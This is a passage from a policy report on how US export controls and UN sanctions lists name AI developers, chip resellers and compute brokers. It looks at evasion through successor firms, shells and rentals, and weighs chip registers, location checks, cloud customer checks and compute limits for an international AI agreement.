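The claim that listing companies changed what governments did has the least evidence. Ryder, Ham and Kee Park conclude in *The Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK* (2025) that sanctions have had little if any effect on North Korea's nuclear programme or its human rights record. After 2017, the effect of the listings is also hard to separate from that of other sanctions. The National Committee on North Korea (NCNK) describes how the Council moved from targeted measures to near-comprehensive sanctions as North Korea stepped up its testing in 2016 and 2017.

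Iran did change its policy in 2015, when it accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and Walsh cited the negotiations as a case where sanctions gave the countries negotiating with it something to offer. But Iran was also under much broader American and European sanctions, and relief from those was probably worth far more to it than removing companies from the UN list.

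## What has happened when AI and chip companies were named on export control lists?

No UN sanctions list names a company for developing AI or selling computing power. The closest comparison is the Entity List, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published in 1997. Liang (2026) explains in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that the list began with parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It later grew to cover activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Since 2019, the United States has listed several Chinese makers of servers, chips and AI models.

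### What an Entity List entry restricts

An entry requires suppliers to get a licence before they send the company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and BIS is likely to refuse. It does not freeze the company's money, and the company can still use its bank accounts, sell its own products and raise money from investors.

| | UN listing | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| What it blocks | Access to money and property | Purchases of items covered by US export rules |
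| Who must comply | Every UN member state | Anyone supplying those items, in any country |
| Votes needed to add a name | Consensus of the committee's fifteen members, or a Council resolution | A majority of the US departments on a review committee |
| Votes needed to change an entry | Consensus, or a Council resolution | All of those departments |

The departments are Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, with the Treasury joining where appropriate, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A single department can block a correction but not a new listing. The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, which is far lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court.

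The US maintains its list more actively than the UN does. In September 2025, a single rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) fixed typographical errors in 27 entries. The UN's Iran list shows amendments to only 11 company entries in its history.

### Sugon and Nettrix

Sugon makes servers and supercomputers. The United States listed it on 21 June 2019 along with three related companies and a research institute, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2019). Nettrix, another server maker, started up that December.

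In August 2024 The New York Times reported that all of Nettrix's top executives had come from Sugon. According to Asia Times' summary of the investigation, they still shared a complex in Kunshan with Sugon. Nettrix had sold servers with Intel and Nvidia chips and Microsoft software to sanctioned Chinese companies and institutions. Semiconductor Packaging News' *Sugon spin-off helps China evade US chip bans* notes that Nettrix denied violating sanctions.

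Asia Times wrote that Nettrix was set up to get around the sanctions. The timing and the staff make that plausible but don't prove it, because engineers at a company that has just lost its American suppliers also have an ordinary commercial reason to leave and start a competitor. Nettrix's executives may have had both motives.

The United States listed Nettrix on 25 March 2025. The Commerce Department said it did so because Nettrix had helped develop Chinese supercomputers and had provided manufacturing capabilities to Sugon, according to Reuters' *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). The department did not need to show that Nettrix was Sugon under another name. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, called Nettrix an "effective cutout" and asked why the previous administration had left a known loophole open.

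There may already be a third company, a newer server firm called Changkuai. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, found the same three names on all ten patents Changkuai had applied for. Those names also appear on patents from Sugon and from Nettrix, and Changkuai and Nettrix advertise their servers in almost identical words. Three shared names are much less likely to be a coincidence than one, so the firms probably share engineers, but the names don't show who owns or controls Changkuai.

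### Inspur's subsidiaries and its California operation

Inspur is one of the world's largest server makers. The United States listed its parent company, Inspur Group, in March 2023 but did not name the subsidiaries. Chip companies and their advisers were unsure whether they had to stop supplying the subsidiaries too, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

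Two years later, the United States listed six of Inspur's subsidiaries in the same rule that named Nettrix. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), covers twelve entities. The Bureau said the six subsidiaries had contributed directly to supercomputers for military use. Their entries also restrict certain foreign-made products. Inspur did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

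These subsidiaries were lawful and openly part of Inspur, a well-known group. The original entry did not cover them because of how the United States had written it. A UN asset freeze would have covered any that Inspur owned or controlled, even without naming them.

Inspur's California operation is closer to the UN cases. After the 2023 listing it changed its name to Aivres but kept the same offices and staff, according to a New York Times investigation that Eastern Mirror, an Indian newspaper, summarised. Asia Times reported in September 2026 that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, which Asia Times called Nvidia's most advanced.

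The Entity List covers foreign parties. When a company in California buys servers from an American supplier, the sale is domestic and needs no export licence. The export rules applied when Aivres shipped the servers abroad, but the buyers there were not on the list either. Chinese customers ultimately used the servers described in the reports.

One such sale shows how many companies can be involved before a chip reaches its user. Aivres sold 32 racks of Blackwell servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by PC Gamer. Aivres had already helped Indosat secure a customer for them, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. Each rack holds 72 chips, making 2,304 in total. INF Tech planned to use them for financial applications and scientific research. All of these companies may have used their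 real names and complied with the rules at the time.

### Huawei's suspected plants and buyers

The United States listed Huawei on 16 May 2019 together with 68 of its foreign affiliates, but it did not do the same with Inspur. The suspected gap in Huawei's listing was companies that were not openly affiliated with it.

In August 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, had warned that Huawei was assembling a network of chip plants under other companies' names. The association believed Huawei had acquired at least two plants and started building three more. Unlisted plants could buy American equipment that Huawei could not. The association's members had a commercial interest in the matter, but the US government evidently shared some of its suspicion. In December 2024, five and a half years after listing Huawei, the government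 listed SwaySure, Qingdao Si'En and another chip company that it linked to Huawei.

Huawei also appears to have obtained chips through another company. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC then suspended shipments to its customer Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei, and the United States listed it in January 2025. The chip is evidence that Huawei got round the restriction, but it doesn't show what Sophgo knew.

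No court has ruled on these allegations. But on 24 November 2026, a New York jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of other crimes, including violating US sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, money laundering and stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*, 2026). In the original indictment, prosecutors alleged that Huawei used Skycom as a front company to do business in Iran, controlling it while telling banks that Skycom was only a partner.

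### Did listing slow down an AI developer?

Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University, develops the GLM family of language models. The United States listed it in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

Zhipu's releases did not visibly slow down after it was listed. It published GLM-4.5, with weights that anyone could download, in July 2025, and GLM-4.6 about two months later. But nobody can know what it would have built with unrestricted access to American chips. Separate rules had barred exports of the best chips to any company in China since 2022, so the listing cut off less access than it seems to.

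Zhipu's fundraising shows more clearly how much an export restriction leaves a company free to do. Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year after it was put on the export control list, and raised about HK$4.3 billion (some $560 million). The shares were still trading that June, according to a market headline shown alongside *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Investors might have paid more if Zhipu hadn't been on the list, so the sale doesn't show that they ignored the restriction. An asset freeze enforced in Hong Kong would have stopped the sale.

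Zhipu also did all this under its own name. It was an independent company with its own models and customers, and it had no listed parent to act as a front for.

### Megaspeed

Compute brokers are a different problem, since being a separate business may be what makes a broker useful to a restricted company. The largest case so far concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers and rented out computing power.

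The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export control violations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean law enforcement officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. It had announced no charges against Megaspeed by 17 November 2026, the date of the statement.

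The United States added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, along with its parent Swiftdata, four related companies in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. The rule also lists "7Road International" as another name for two of the companies. BIS named the parent, several subsidiaries and an alias on the first day, which it had not done with Inspur Group.

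Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. A company can decide not to sell without a vote or published evidence, and this decision mattered a great deal because Nvidia made the chips. But other firms may not learn of such a decision, so the customer can still buy the same chips through a reseller.

The sums involved are very large. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) collects three figures from other outlets:

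- Bloomberg estimated from trade records that Megaspeed acquired about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment.
- A source told Reuters that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.
- Singapore records show that Apex prepaid up to $474 million under a contract with Megaspeed.

The first figure is for hardware and the other two are for services, so they can't be added together. None of them measures how many chips went to China. A customer in Hangzhou can use a chip that stays in Malaysia, and the rentals may have been legal.

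Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, Liang reports. Alibaba promised to use every legal avenue. It had already sued in June 2026 over a separate US Defense Department list and won an initial victory, according to 每日经济新闻.

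The Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore also barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

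Singapore cooperated in this case, unlike the governments in many of the UN's cases. It sent its own officers to the inspection even though a US listing does not bind it. Malaysia, for example, had not answered the UN panel's questions about Glocom when the panel reported.

### Prosecutions of chip resellers

By November 2026, the US Department of Justice under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Most of the public information about these cases still comes from prosecutors.

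The best-known defendant is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a former executive and board member of the American server maker Supermicro. The indictment against Liaw and two others became public on 19 March 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the three sent Supermicro's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant, according to Fortune (2026).

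In an earlier case, Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a small company in Texas, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Prosecutors valued the scheme at $160 million or more. After BIS agents stopped one shipment in Atlanta, Hsu switched to a network of warehouses around New York. Investigators allege that workers there put labels with a fake company name on the Nvidia chips, according to The Wire China. Such labels cost even less than a shell company. Investigators accuse Fanyue Gong, one of two other men indicted that December, of organising the relabelling.

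Singapore also has a case involving servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 prosecutors added fraud and money laundering charges against four people and charged four companies. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that in November a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers.

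Researchers can trace only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, through companies without the usual credentials. These are minimum figures from the records C4ADS could find, and the amounts in the criminal cases are far larger.

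These prosecutions mostly concern where the goods went. Exporting the best Nvidia chips to any buyer in China requires a licence, so a smuggler can break the law without supplying a listed company. A list of names helps only if the real customer is on it and the investigator can identify that customer.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

When a listed company rents access to chips, the chips may stay where they are, leaving no shipment to trace. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company listed in 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips. An Entity List entry restricts supplying a company with goods, software and technology, but, as Radar Digital notes, it does not by itself ban renting the company computing time.

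A new US rule partly closed this gap on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the details.

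"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 manages about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations, so the threshold is equivalent to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758$$

The 2,304 chips in Indosat's order would be about three times the H100 figure even if they were no faster than an H100, and they are considerably faster.

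The rule applies whether or not the customer is on a list. A new Chinese company would be covered on the day it opened, and changing its name would make no difference. It could still hide its headquarters or parent. A large customer might also try to spread its work among data centres, which the rule partly addresses by adding up the chips in "linked" data centres that work as one. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

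This approach also treats every company in a country alike. A Shanghai hospital and a military laboratory face the same rule once they rent enough chips, although BIS can decide their licence applications differently.

### The rule on half-owned companies

On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule that extended the Entity List to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed companies. It counts stakes much as the Treasury's rule for financial sanctions does. If several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest applies. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

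WireScreen, a company that maps the ownership of Chinese businesses, estimated that the rule would raise the number of restricted Chinese companies from about 1,300 to about 20,000. WireScreen sells the kind of data that exporters would need, and any such count depends on how complete the ownership records are. Even so, the size of the increase helps explain why the rule alarmed exporters. BIS would not publish the roughly 18,700 additional names, so each exporter would have to find them itself.

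The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless the United States extends the suspension again.

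DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of the truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended the suspension of its own restrictions on 16 American entities for two months. China had enough leverage to get the stricter rule put on hold without a UN-style veto.

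The rule would have closed only some of the gaps described here. It would cover any foreign subsidiary that Inspur owned at least half of. It would not cover Nettrix solely because its executives came from Sugon, and it would not have covered Megaspeed before November 2026, because Megaspeed had no known listed owner. It also would not require an export licence for a server that Aivres bought inside the United States.

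### How the delays compare with the UN cases

The table compares how long it took other companies to take up a listed company's business with how long it took the United States or the UN to list those other companies.

| Listed company | Other company or name | Listing to first known activity | Listing to the other's own listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon (US) | Nettrix | 6 months | 5 years 9 months |
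| Inspur (US) | Six subsidiaries | Already active | 2 years |
| Inspur (US) | Aivres | At most 14 months | Still a gap in September 2026, after 3 years 6 months |
| Huawei (US) | SwaySure | Unknown | 5 years 6 months |
| KOMID (UN) | Green Pine | At most 13 months | 3 years |
| Shahid Hemmat (UN) | Tiz Pars | At most 4 months | 3 years 5 months |
| Pars Aviation Services (UN) | Yas Air | 9 to 21 months | 5 years 9 months |
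| OMM (UN) | New owners for 13 ships | At most 210 days | 19 months, when the UN listed the ships |

The United States was no faster overall, even though it needs no agreement from Russia or China. These cases are too few to show a typical delay for either list, but they suggest that the veto is not the only reason lists fall behind. Governments also need time to find the companies, and listing them can hurt domestic businesses. Sinocism predicted that the March 2025 listings would cost large American chip firms revenue.

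The United States acted faster than the UN once a case was public. It listed Nettrix less than eight months after the newspaper investigation, while the UN took two years after the panel's report to list Green Pine and one year to list OMM's ships. A new administration took office during those eight months, which may have mattered as much as the investigation.

The AI and chip companies are least like the UN-listed ones in their use of disguise. Green Pine and KOMID worked for the North Korean state, and Shahid Hemmat ordered goods under the name Tiz Pars. Nettrix might be a real competitor, Inspur's subsidiaries were openly part of the group, and INF Tech was only a customer. The government may have listed such companies late because it had no good reason to restrict them earlier, rather than because it failed to catch evasion.

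Chinese AI companies have also had less reason than OMM to disappear, because China does not enforce the Entity List. Sugon, Inspur, Huawei and Zhipu could all keep their names, staff and most of their customers at home, while OMM stood to lose the use of its ships abroad. An AI company that expected to lose its bank accounts in China would have a much stronger reason to prepare successor companies, as OMM did.

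## How could an AI agreement name the firms it restricts?

An agreement could restrict AI firms by applying its limits to their staff, chips or buildings instead of to named companies. Some of these are much harder to replace than a name.

### What a firm can replace

Smugglers can set up a shell company online in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

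A trained model is also easy to move. It consists of numbers called weights, which anyone with access can copy. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes.

A company can change its name more easily than it can replace or hide its staff, chips and buildings. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers in total, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would have cost roughly $3 billion. That many chips would draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines for such a site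 are visible in satellite images.

A firm that can't buy chips openly has to wait longer for them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers took six months to get about 8,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

| What the firm replaces | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | Some paperwork | Days |
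| Legal person | A few thousand dollars | Hours or days |
| Model weights | Almost nothing, if it has a copy | Under an hour |
| Staff | New contracts, if they move together | Weeks if they move, years to train others |
| Chips | About $31,000 per H100 in 2025 | Days from stock, months through smugglers |
| Data centre site | Rent, or a very large investment | Days to rent, probably a year or more to build |
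| Power supply | 70 megawatts for 100,000 H100s | Probably a year or more for a new large connection |

The times for names, staff, sites, power and chips bought from stock are rough judgements. The other entries follow from the figures above.

Sites and power are the hardest things to replace, but a developer doesn't need to own either. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese users could rent computing power equal to 670,000 H100 chips. That would raise China's access to advanced computing power by about 60 percent.

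A large developer would therefore find it hard to disappear, and its name in the agreement would probably stay accurate for years. Naming it is more likely to fail because a sister company takes over the restricted work, with a copy of the weights and a few hundred of the staff, while the developer keeps its name. Green Pine took over KOMID's business in much the same way.

A small developer is much harder to keep on a list. Twenty people who rent chips and build on openly published model weights could start again as a new company within weeks, losing little more than some customers and perhaps their investors.

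A broker may need only a new registration and a supplier to continue under a new name. The supplier is harder to get, since chipmakers can
refuse to sell, as Nvidia did when it stopped supplying Megaspeed long before the US government listed the company. But a broker that already has its chips can transfer them on paper to a new shell company, as IRISL did with its ships, and keep renting them out from the same racks.

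### Fifty names, checked once a year

Suppose an agreement lists 40 brokers and 10 developers and corrects the list once a year. An entry is out of date once the firm's restricted business continues under an unlisted name. Nobody has measured how often this happens to either group, but suppose the rate is $r = 1.4$ a year for brokers, so that half their entries are out of date within six months, and $r = 0.1$ for developers, so that half are out of date within seven years.

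The average share of correct entries between reviews $T$ years apart is, as for the ships,

$$\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

| Average number of correct entries | 40 brokers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | 22 | 9.5 |
| Quarterly review | 34 | 9.9 |
| Yearly review, using information a year old | 5 | 8.6 |

With a yearly review, about 31 of the 50 entries are correct on average, and nearly all the wrong ones are brokers. The number of correct broker entries depends heavily on the assumed renaming rate. It would be 30 at the rate IRISL renamed its ships, and 9 at OMM's early rate.

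The last row matters most, because the UN took a year to list OMM's ships after its panel reported their new names. With a year's delay, the list of brokers would be nearly useless, but the list of developers would still be mostly right. More frequent reviews would help with brokers only if the reviewers could also act quickly.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Three bills in the US Congress take different approaches. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. It would cover the plants of five Chinese chipmakers (CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC), according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to check whether someone has diverted them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control rentals of computing power.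 The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

Researchers have also proposed international arrangements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would give every advanced chip a unique digital identity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide register of chips and their owners. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model.

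| Proposal | How it identifies what it restricts | Who would keep the information current |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Five named chipmakers with their affiliates, and whole countries | Congress, for the five names in the bill |
| Remote Access Security Act (Senate text) | Users by country | No list of firms to update |
| Chip Security Act | Individual exported chips | Exporters, under Commerce Department rules |
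| Secure Chips Agreement | Individual chips | Producers, sellers and resellers |
| Worldwide chip register | Serial numbers and owners | Possibly a new international body |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Size of training runs, and chips by location and serial number | Each state, every 90 days |

Only the MATCH Act relies on named firms, and it names companies with factories, which are much harder to move than a broker's office. It would also ban sales of the most essential equipment to any destination in a country of concern, which would cover a plant that Huawei ran under another company's name.

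*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the MATCH and Chip Security Acts were due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill. Negotiations on that bill were still under way in mid-November.

### Naming companies

Publishing a firm's name takes little effort and lets every bank and chip seller know at once whom to refuse, but governments first have to agree on the names. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would form the first executive council and decide by consensus. If that council also kept a list of restricted firms, each country could block the listing of its own developers, and most of the leading developers are in those two countries. The UN committees had an easier task, since North Korea had no seat on the Security Council and Iran never had a veto there.

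A list might also include the wrong company. A developer wrongly cut off from chips for a year might never catch up with its competitors, even if a court later cleared it. The agreement would need an appeal body that could see the evidence, which governments often want to keep secret.

Limits per company are especially easy to evade. rebuilding.tech explains that under one exception in the Biden administration's AI export rules, which are no longer in effect, firms in many countries could each have received up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, with no limit for the country as a whole. Ten shell companies could therefore have received 17,000 a year.

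### Naming people

The North Korea panel often made progress by following individuals such as Kang Mun Kil from one company to another. The same method could work even better for frontier AI, because so few people have the necessary experience. Scher and colleagues quote the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget.

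But an engineer who took a job at a company differs from a man who ran fronts for a nuclear programme. Freezing the engineer's salary because of the employer's conduct would be hard to defend in court, and Kadi's case shows how much evidence a European court can demand. Any government that wanted its own programme could also use a public list of key researchers to decide whom to recruit.

Under a milder alternative in the draft treaty, inspectors would interview researchers and monitor where former researchers work. If forty people from a restricted laboratory joined the same new company, the inspectors would have good reason to visit it. Such monitoring would be less useful against brokers, which can replace a director much more easily than a laboratory can replace its senior researchers.

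### Registering chips and sites

A chip's serial number could identify AI hardware even after its owner changes, as the IMO number does for ships. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. Sellers would update the register at every sale, so a new shell company would appear in it as the owner of chips that were already registered.

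Chip manufacturing is concentrated enough to make this practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants that could, in 2023, make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. The think tank CNAS (2025) suggests a smaller step, requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department whenever controlled chips leave the country or change owners.

Chips already sold are harder to register. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends a census based on manufacturers' sales records. The census would miss chips whose records end at a false buyer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware.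 A firm could add old, unregistered chips to its registered ones and exceed a limit without the regulator noticing.

A register records where a chip should be, so someone also has to check where it is. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after $t$ seconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

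$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so a chip in Beijing can't pass as one in Singapore, as long as nobody has extracted its secret key. A slow answer proves much less, since the network may simply be busy.

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require this method. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also allow periodic inspections, or certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random, because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. With certificates, the Commerce Department would have to check who owns the company that signs, because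 Inspur's operation in California was also an American company by address.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that location checks would be affordable and would give investigators useful leads, but had significant shortcomings. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. The UN never had such a body for IRISL's fleet. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the Commerce Department require a report when a check fails, so investigators would not have to wait for a government to volunteer the information.

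The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia fears losing the trust of customers abroad, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

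The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the check would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal what it was computing. This addresses most of a commercial customer's worries about secrecy, but probably not a defence ministry's, because a register would show how many chips the ministry had and where.

It also means the check can't show whether a restricted developer is renting the chip, just as an IMO number couldn't show who controlled a ship.

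### Checking who rents computing power

Cloud providers could find out who is using the chips. FDD Action (2026), which supports the Remote Access Security Act, wants providers to check their customers' identities, much as banks do. According to IAPS, the Senate's version of the bill defines restricted users by country, covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as Hong Kong and Macau. Restricted users include the governments of these places, companies located or headquartered there, and people under their jurisdiction.

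Like the US data centre rule of November 2026, this definition would cover a new company in Shanghai without anyone having to list it, but it might not cover a Singapore company that a Shanghai developer secretly controlled. The provider would have to discover the connection, and the firms in the *Global Shell Games* experiment often skipped a simpler check.

The Senate text also applies only to customers who rent basic computing infrastructure. A restricted developer could instead train its model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the system. IAPS recommends covering these platforms.

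Cloud checks would be most useful for large orders. A provider that rents out 10,000 chips has a strong reason to find out who is paying, and it can monitor how much computing power the customer uses. But a small developer that spreads its work among several providers could look like an ordinary customer to each of them.

### Covering affiliates and successors automatically

The MATCH Act would cover all subsidiaries and affiliates of the five chipmakers it names, which would avoid the gap that left Inspur's subsidiaries free to buy chips for two years. A rule based on ownership would still miss a successor company with different owners.

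An agreement could go further and presume that a company is a listed firm's successor if it takes over enough of the firm's assets or staff, unless the company can show otherwise. An asset test would have covered the new owners of OMM's ships without a separate listing for each, and a staff test would have covered Nettrix, whose top executives all came from Sugon.

It would also cover many ordinary start-ups, because AI researchers often leave large companies to found their own. A successor test based on chips would be fairer, especially if a register recorded chip transfers. But a large developer might rent all its chips, and investigators would need to examine both models to show that a successor had copied the developer's weights.

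The burden of proof would also cause disputes. Automatic coverage would make a mistake like the EU's first listing of IRISL more harmful, since one poorly supported listing could freeze the assets of dozens of companies.

### Limiting an activity

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by applying to everyone, so a developer that changed its name would still face the same limits. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility.

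Under the rule, inspectors would also not have to prove what a developer intended, because the draft counts unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Intended use was a question the Iran panel often could not settle.

A developer could still stay just below the limits by splitting up its work, much as most of Iran's purchases reportedly fell below the control thresholds. The 16-chip limit would make this slow, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$ operations. The draft also forbids states to divide up or network chips to get around the rule.

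The limits would go out of date too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer could get as much ability from $10^{24}$ operations as from $9 \times 10^{24}$ at the start. The draft would restrict research to try to slow this down.

Officials would have only a few numbers to update instead of fifty names. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. This is faster than the UN's procedure, though either country could still let an urgent correction expire.

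Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than for a list of names. For any training run above the lower limit, the developer would have to show officials all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Few companies would accept this willingly. The draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centres, but these are also among the likelier places for a government to hide a forbidden project.

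### Duties on the home state

Each government that joined the draft treaty would have to stop every entity in its jurisdiction from breaking the limits. The duty would fall on governments because they can inspect the buildings, cut off the power and question the staff. It would also cover a company's successors, as long as they stayed in the same country.

The duty works only if the government is willing to carry it out. North Korea was never going to close its own arms companies, and other governments often did nothing. A home state might protect an AI developer for the same reasons it would protect an arms maker, or because the developer was important to its economy.

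The draft therefore provides for outside checks. States would file their registers of chips within 120 days and update them every 90 days, and the United States and China would each run their own verification. Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, but the executive council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block inspections of its own data centres. Cheating by these two countries would matter most, and satellites and informants would be the main ways to detect it.

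If a state or company still refuses to comply, the draft calls for trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before any use of force. Asset restrictions and visa bans on particular firms and people would need a list of names, and the draft doesn't specify who would keep that list.
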